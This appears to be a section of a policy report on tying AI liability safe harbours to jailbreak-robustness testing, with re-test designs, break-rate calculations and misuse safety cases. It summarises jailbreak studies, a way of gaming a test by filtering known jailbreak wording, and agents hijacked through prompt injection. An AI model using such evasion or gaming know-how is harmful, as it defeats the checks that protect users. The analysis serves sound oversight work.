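A second team can check this by retesting certified systems with fresh attacks. The regulator should choose the team and not tell it the first score. The team would write new attacks to the same specification and use the same grading and number of attempts, because these details can change the results. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two jailbreak methods just by changing the number and arrangement of attempts.

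Fresh attacks may be harder than the old ones, so the team should also run both sets on a reference model whose developer has seen neither.

| | Old attacks missed | Fresh attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Certified product | 0.5% | 4% |
| Reference model | 3% | 6% |

In this invented example, the product is six times as resistant as the reference model to the old attacks but only 1.5 times as resistant to the new ones. Most of its apparent advantage came from preparation for the test or for very similar attacks.

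A separate test with a different design cannot replace this kind of re-test. In July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two of the four models it tested. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in the same month, Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation and found no model fully resistant. The results need not conflict, because FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal only if it worked on at least 54 of 72 requests. But a court could not use either test to check the other's results.

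The regulator could also give a team, say, $50,000 and a month to get a weak model through the test by any means, then attack the model with new methods. The team could cheaply add a filter that recognises the wording of known jailbreaks, for example. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have blocked widely shared prompts in this way, so they rewrote the prompts and kept only the underlying techniques. If the team gets a weak model through, a pass should not protect anyone from liability until the testers fix the problem.

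### Does the certificate cover the system in use?

A regulator can check whether customers receive the certified configuration by secretly buying ordinary accounts and running the certification test on them on random dates. If the certified configuration blocks 99% of attacks but the ordinary accounts block 94%, customers are getting a less robust product than the one that was certified.

Researchers should also record how attackers later break certified systems. Suppose attackers seriously break 50 of these systems, 40 of them through long conversations or an agent's tools, which the test did not cover. The test then covered the methods used in only a fifth of the breaks, and the safe harbour should apply only to the kinds of attack tested.

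Current tests leave out much of what customers use. Neither MLCommons' benchmark nor FAR.AI's covers agents, and Maple and colleagues also leave out images and longer conversations. Passing either test should not protect a company whose agent was hijacked and emptied a customer's bank account.

A safe harbour for a hosted model should not cover a downloadable version of it. AISI's Xander Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

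### How long can the protection last?

Researchers would measure how long certified systems withstand attack by recording the time from each system's certification to its first serious break. If a developer withdraws a system after seven months without a break, those seven months still count as evidence, just as a red team's unsuccessful hours count towards attacker effort.

Suppose every certified system has the same chance q each month that someone finds a serious new break. The share of systems that nobody has broken after t months is

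(1 − q)^t

With a monthly chance of 1%, attackers will have broken 9.6% of certified systems after ten months and 10.5% after 11. If a legislature wants protection to end before attackers have broken more than a tenth of certified systems, it can last ten months. In general, the limit in months is

t = ln(0.9) / ln(1 − q)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table rounds the limit down to whole months.

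| Monthly chance of a serious new break | Longest protection period | Share broken after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 105 months | 1.2% |
| 0.5% | 21 months | 5.8% |
| 1% | 10 months | 11.4% |
| 2% | 5 months | 21.5% |
| 5% | 2 months | 46.0% |
| 10% | 1 month | 71.8% |

Doubling the monthly chance of a serious break roughly halves the period a certificate can cover. A one-year certificate, which would suit most buyers, needs a monthly chance below about 0.87%. To be 95% confident of that, a regulator would have to observe about 340 system-months without a serious break, for example 29 systems for a year. If one system broke, the requirement would rise to about 540 system-months.

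Such a record seems unachievable if any universal jailbreak counts as a serious break, because AISI has found one in every system whose safeguards it tested. It may be achievable under a narrower definition, such as one that counts only universal jailbreaks an attacker could find within a stated budget.

The chance of a break will probably change over time. Many people attack a new model in its first week, so the risk may be highest then. A new attack tool can also break many systems at once. If a tool that breaks every certified system has a 1% chance of appearing each month, the expected share of broken systems is the same as in the table, but the actual share will be either none or all of them. The regulator would therefore need the power to suspend every affected certificate on the same day.

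A broken system is also less dangerous if its developer repairs it quickly. If a system has a 2% chance of a new break each month, a developer that takes two weeks to fix each one leaves the system open to a known break about 1% of the time, while a developer that takes three months leaves it open about 6% of the time. A regulator could measure this share and allow longer protection for developers that respond quickly.

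### The records available in 2026

No published study seems to have linked robustness scores to later breaks or incidents. Some of the records needed for such a study exist, but they are scattered and mostly private.

| Record | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Public results from FAR.AI, Gray Swan and MLCommons | Repeated scores for the same systems on old and fresh attacks |
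| Jailbreaks | Public posts, and private reports to developers and governments | One list with the date, severity and affected version of each |
| Repair times | A few dated cases, including Fable 5 | Regular figures from every developer |
| Incidents | Confidential reports to California, and some accounts of misuse | Public counts that show whether the attacker used a jailbreak |
| Misuse that developers detect | Developers' own logs | Access for independent researchers |

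California's incident reports will miss most of the successful attacks that a follow-up study needs. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a portal through which developers and the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. According to the National Law Review, these include stolen model weights, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. That list does not mention a universal jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the state to review developers' reports but lets it choose whether to review reports from the public.

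Developers probably have the best data. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of Fable 5 customers' data to study and stop jailbreaks. AISI also learns how developers respond to the breaks it finds, because they try to fix them and report back, as Davies told The New York Times (republished in The Star).

Accounts of real misuse seldom include enough detail for a study. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These reports are good reasons to take the threat seriously, but researchers would need to know which model, version and method the attackers used to compare incidents with test scores.

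Better records would not require new technology. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked information and incident sharing second among priorities for AI security. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. The tool will help only if developers respond to the reports.

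### From attacker effort to expected harm

Serious incidents are too rare to study quickly, so a regulator would have to estimate the harm a successful attack could cause. A safety case can provide such an estimate. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can show that a model lacks the ability to cause the harm, or that its safeguards withstand a red team. The red team should work separately from the people who build the safeguards and be given advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than the red team does.

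Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the second kind for a hypothetical developer. They consider novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The argument goes as follows:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get answers. For each of them, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent evading safeguards.
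3. A separate team measures how long it takes to replace a banned account, and the developer adds this time for each ban.
4. The developer combines the results with experts' estimates of how many people try, how long they persist and how much damage they do if they succeed.

Expected yearly harm is then

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a successful one. p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) is the distribution of time spent across attempts. The integral is the average chance of success. Safeguards lower it by using up attackers' time. Someone who spends one month on useful work and two months evading safeguards has the same chance of success as someone who spends one month with an unprotected model.

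An example with invented numbers shows how much evasion time matters. The last two columns assume that an attacker spends one or two extra months on evasion for every month of useful work.

| Attacker gives up after | Share of attackers | Success without AI | With an unprotected model | One extra month | Two extra months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 40% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
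| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Successes per 100 attempts | | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

With 100 attempts a year and $100 million of damage per success, the unprotected model adds $81 million a year to the harm expected without AI. Safeguards that take attackers one extra month to get past reduce this to $23 million, and safeguards that take two extra months reduce it to $5 million. The second extra month prevents $18 million of expected harm a year in this example, but it would prevent none if every attacker gave up after a month.

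Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable limit, because novices still need time to carry out their plans. The hypothetical developer promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month, so it would act before the risk exceeds the limit.

This method is useful for a safe harbour because it separates measurements from guesses. A second red team can check the evasion time, and a regulator can check whether the developer kept its one-month promise. Nobody can measure how many people will attempt an attack or how long they will persist, and Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A developer that picks cautious values for every input may get false alarms, while one that picks favourable values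 will make almost any product look safe.

The method also works poorly when an attacker needs only a few answers or can cause harm within days. This makes it unsuitable for most prompt injection, because a hijacked agent can send away money or data in seconds, and a promise to fix the flaw within a month would not prevent that harm.

### Matching the protection to the evidence

Stronger protection does more damage if the evidence behind it is wrong, so each higher level of protection should require more evidence.

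| Evidence | Strongest protection it supports | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An independent tester reports a pass on a published test | A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care against the kinds of attack in the test | Victims can still prove carelessness |
| A blind re-test of the deployed system with fresh attacks confirms the result | Protection from punitive damages | The developer has probably made a real effort, and victims still receive compensation |
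| Passing systems suffer far fewer serious breaks throughout the protection period | An affirmative defence to claims over the kinds of attack studied | Victims lose compensation, so the score has to predict what happens in real use |
| Certification itself reduces total harm, including rare disasters, and victims have another source of compensation | Immunity | Courts can no longer correct a mistake |

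The level of protection should also depend on the type of harm. A follow-up study could produce good evidence about the hijacking of customer service agents within a year or two, because there are many such agents and failures are fairly common. It could not do this for biological weapons, because even one disaster would be unacceptable.

Some companies have nevertheless sought protection from liability for those disasters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced models. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and OpenAI later retreated from its support.

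### Conditions on the protection

Every safe harbour should have an expiry date based on the measured rate of new successful attacks. Until someone has measured that rate, a legislature could start with a short period, such as six months, and let the regulator extend it as evidence accumulates. A developer that changes its safeguards should have to show that the certified result still applies.

Protection should end if a developer knows of a serious break and doesn't fix it by a deadline. The time allowed should run from when a report reaches an independent body such as CERT/CC, because otherwise a developer could extend its protection by ignoring reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think fear of liability may already lead companies to do this. The deadline should come with a limit on needless refusals by the model.

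Developers should have to report breaks and near misses as a condition of protection. A report should not itself end the protection, because that would give developers a reason not to look for problems. They should lose protection if they hide a break or fail to fix one. Each report should name the certified version and the route of attack, so that researchers can compare the reports with test scores.

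Testers must be able to fail a developer without losing business. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and the industry they audit. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. For a safe harbour, the regulator should go further and assign testers to developers.

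### Would the evidence ever arrive?

Supporters of safe harbours can object that these requirements are impossible to meet. Developers replace models within months, so the systems in a one-year study may no longer be on sale when it ends. Researchers would have to assume that results for old systems apply to new ones. If disasters stay rare, no study will show that certification prevents them.

Supporters can also argue against waiting for better evidence. Courts will decide cases in the meantime, with or without it, and their decisions may be harder to predict than the results of an imperfect test. Developers would also have less reason to pay for testing if passing gave them no legal protection, so a legislature that insists on evidence before creating a safe harbour might prevent that evidence from being collected.

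Opponents are more worried that if a legislature acts too soon, companies that benefit from a safe harbour will lobby to keep it, even if later studies find that passing systems break as often as failing ones. The people harmed in the meantime would have been subjected to an experiment without their consent. Opponents can add that courts don't need a safe harbour to use tests, because a judge can already consider a score as evidence of reasonable care.

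A temporary law would meet some of these objections. A legislature could grant a rebuttable presumption for three years to developers that submit to blind re-tests and share their records of successful attacks on their models. The presumption would lapse unless the legislature renewed it, so developers that wanted to keep it would have to produce the evidence. Victims could still win compensation during those years, though some would find it harder.

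The trial would work only if enough developers joined, and they may not be willing to reveal their worst failures in exchange for a weak presumption. A government could add other rewards that do not reduce what victims can recover, such as access to public contracts.
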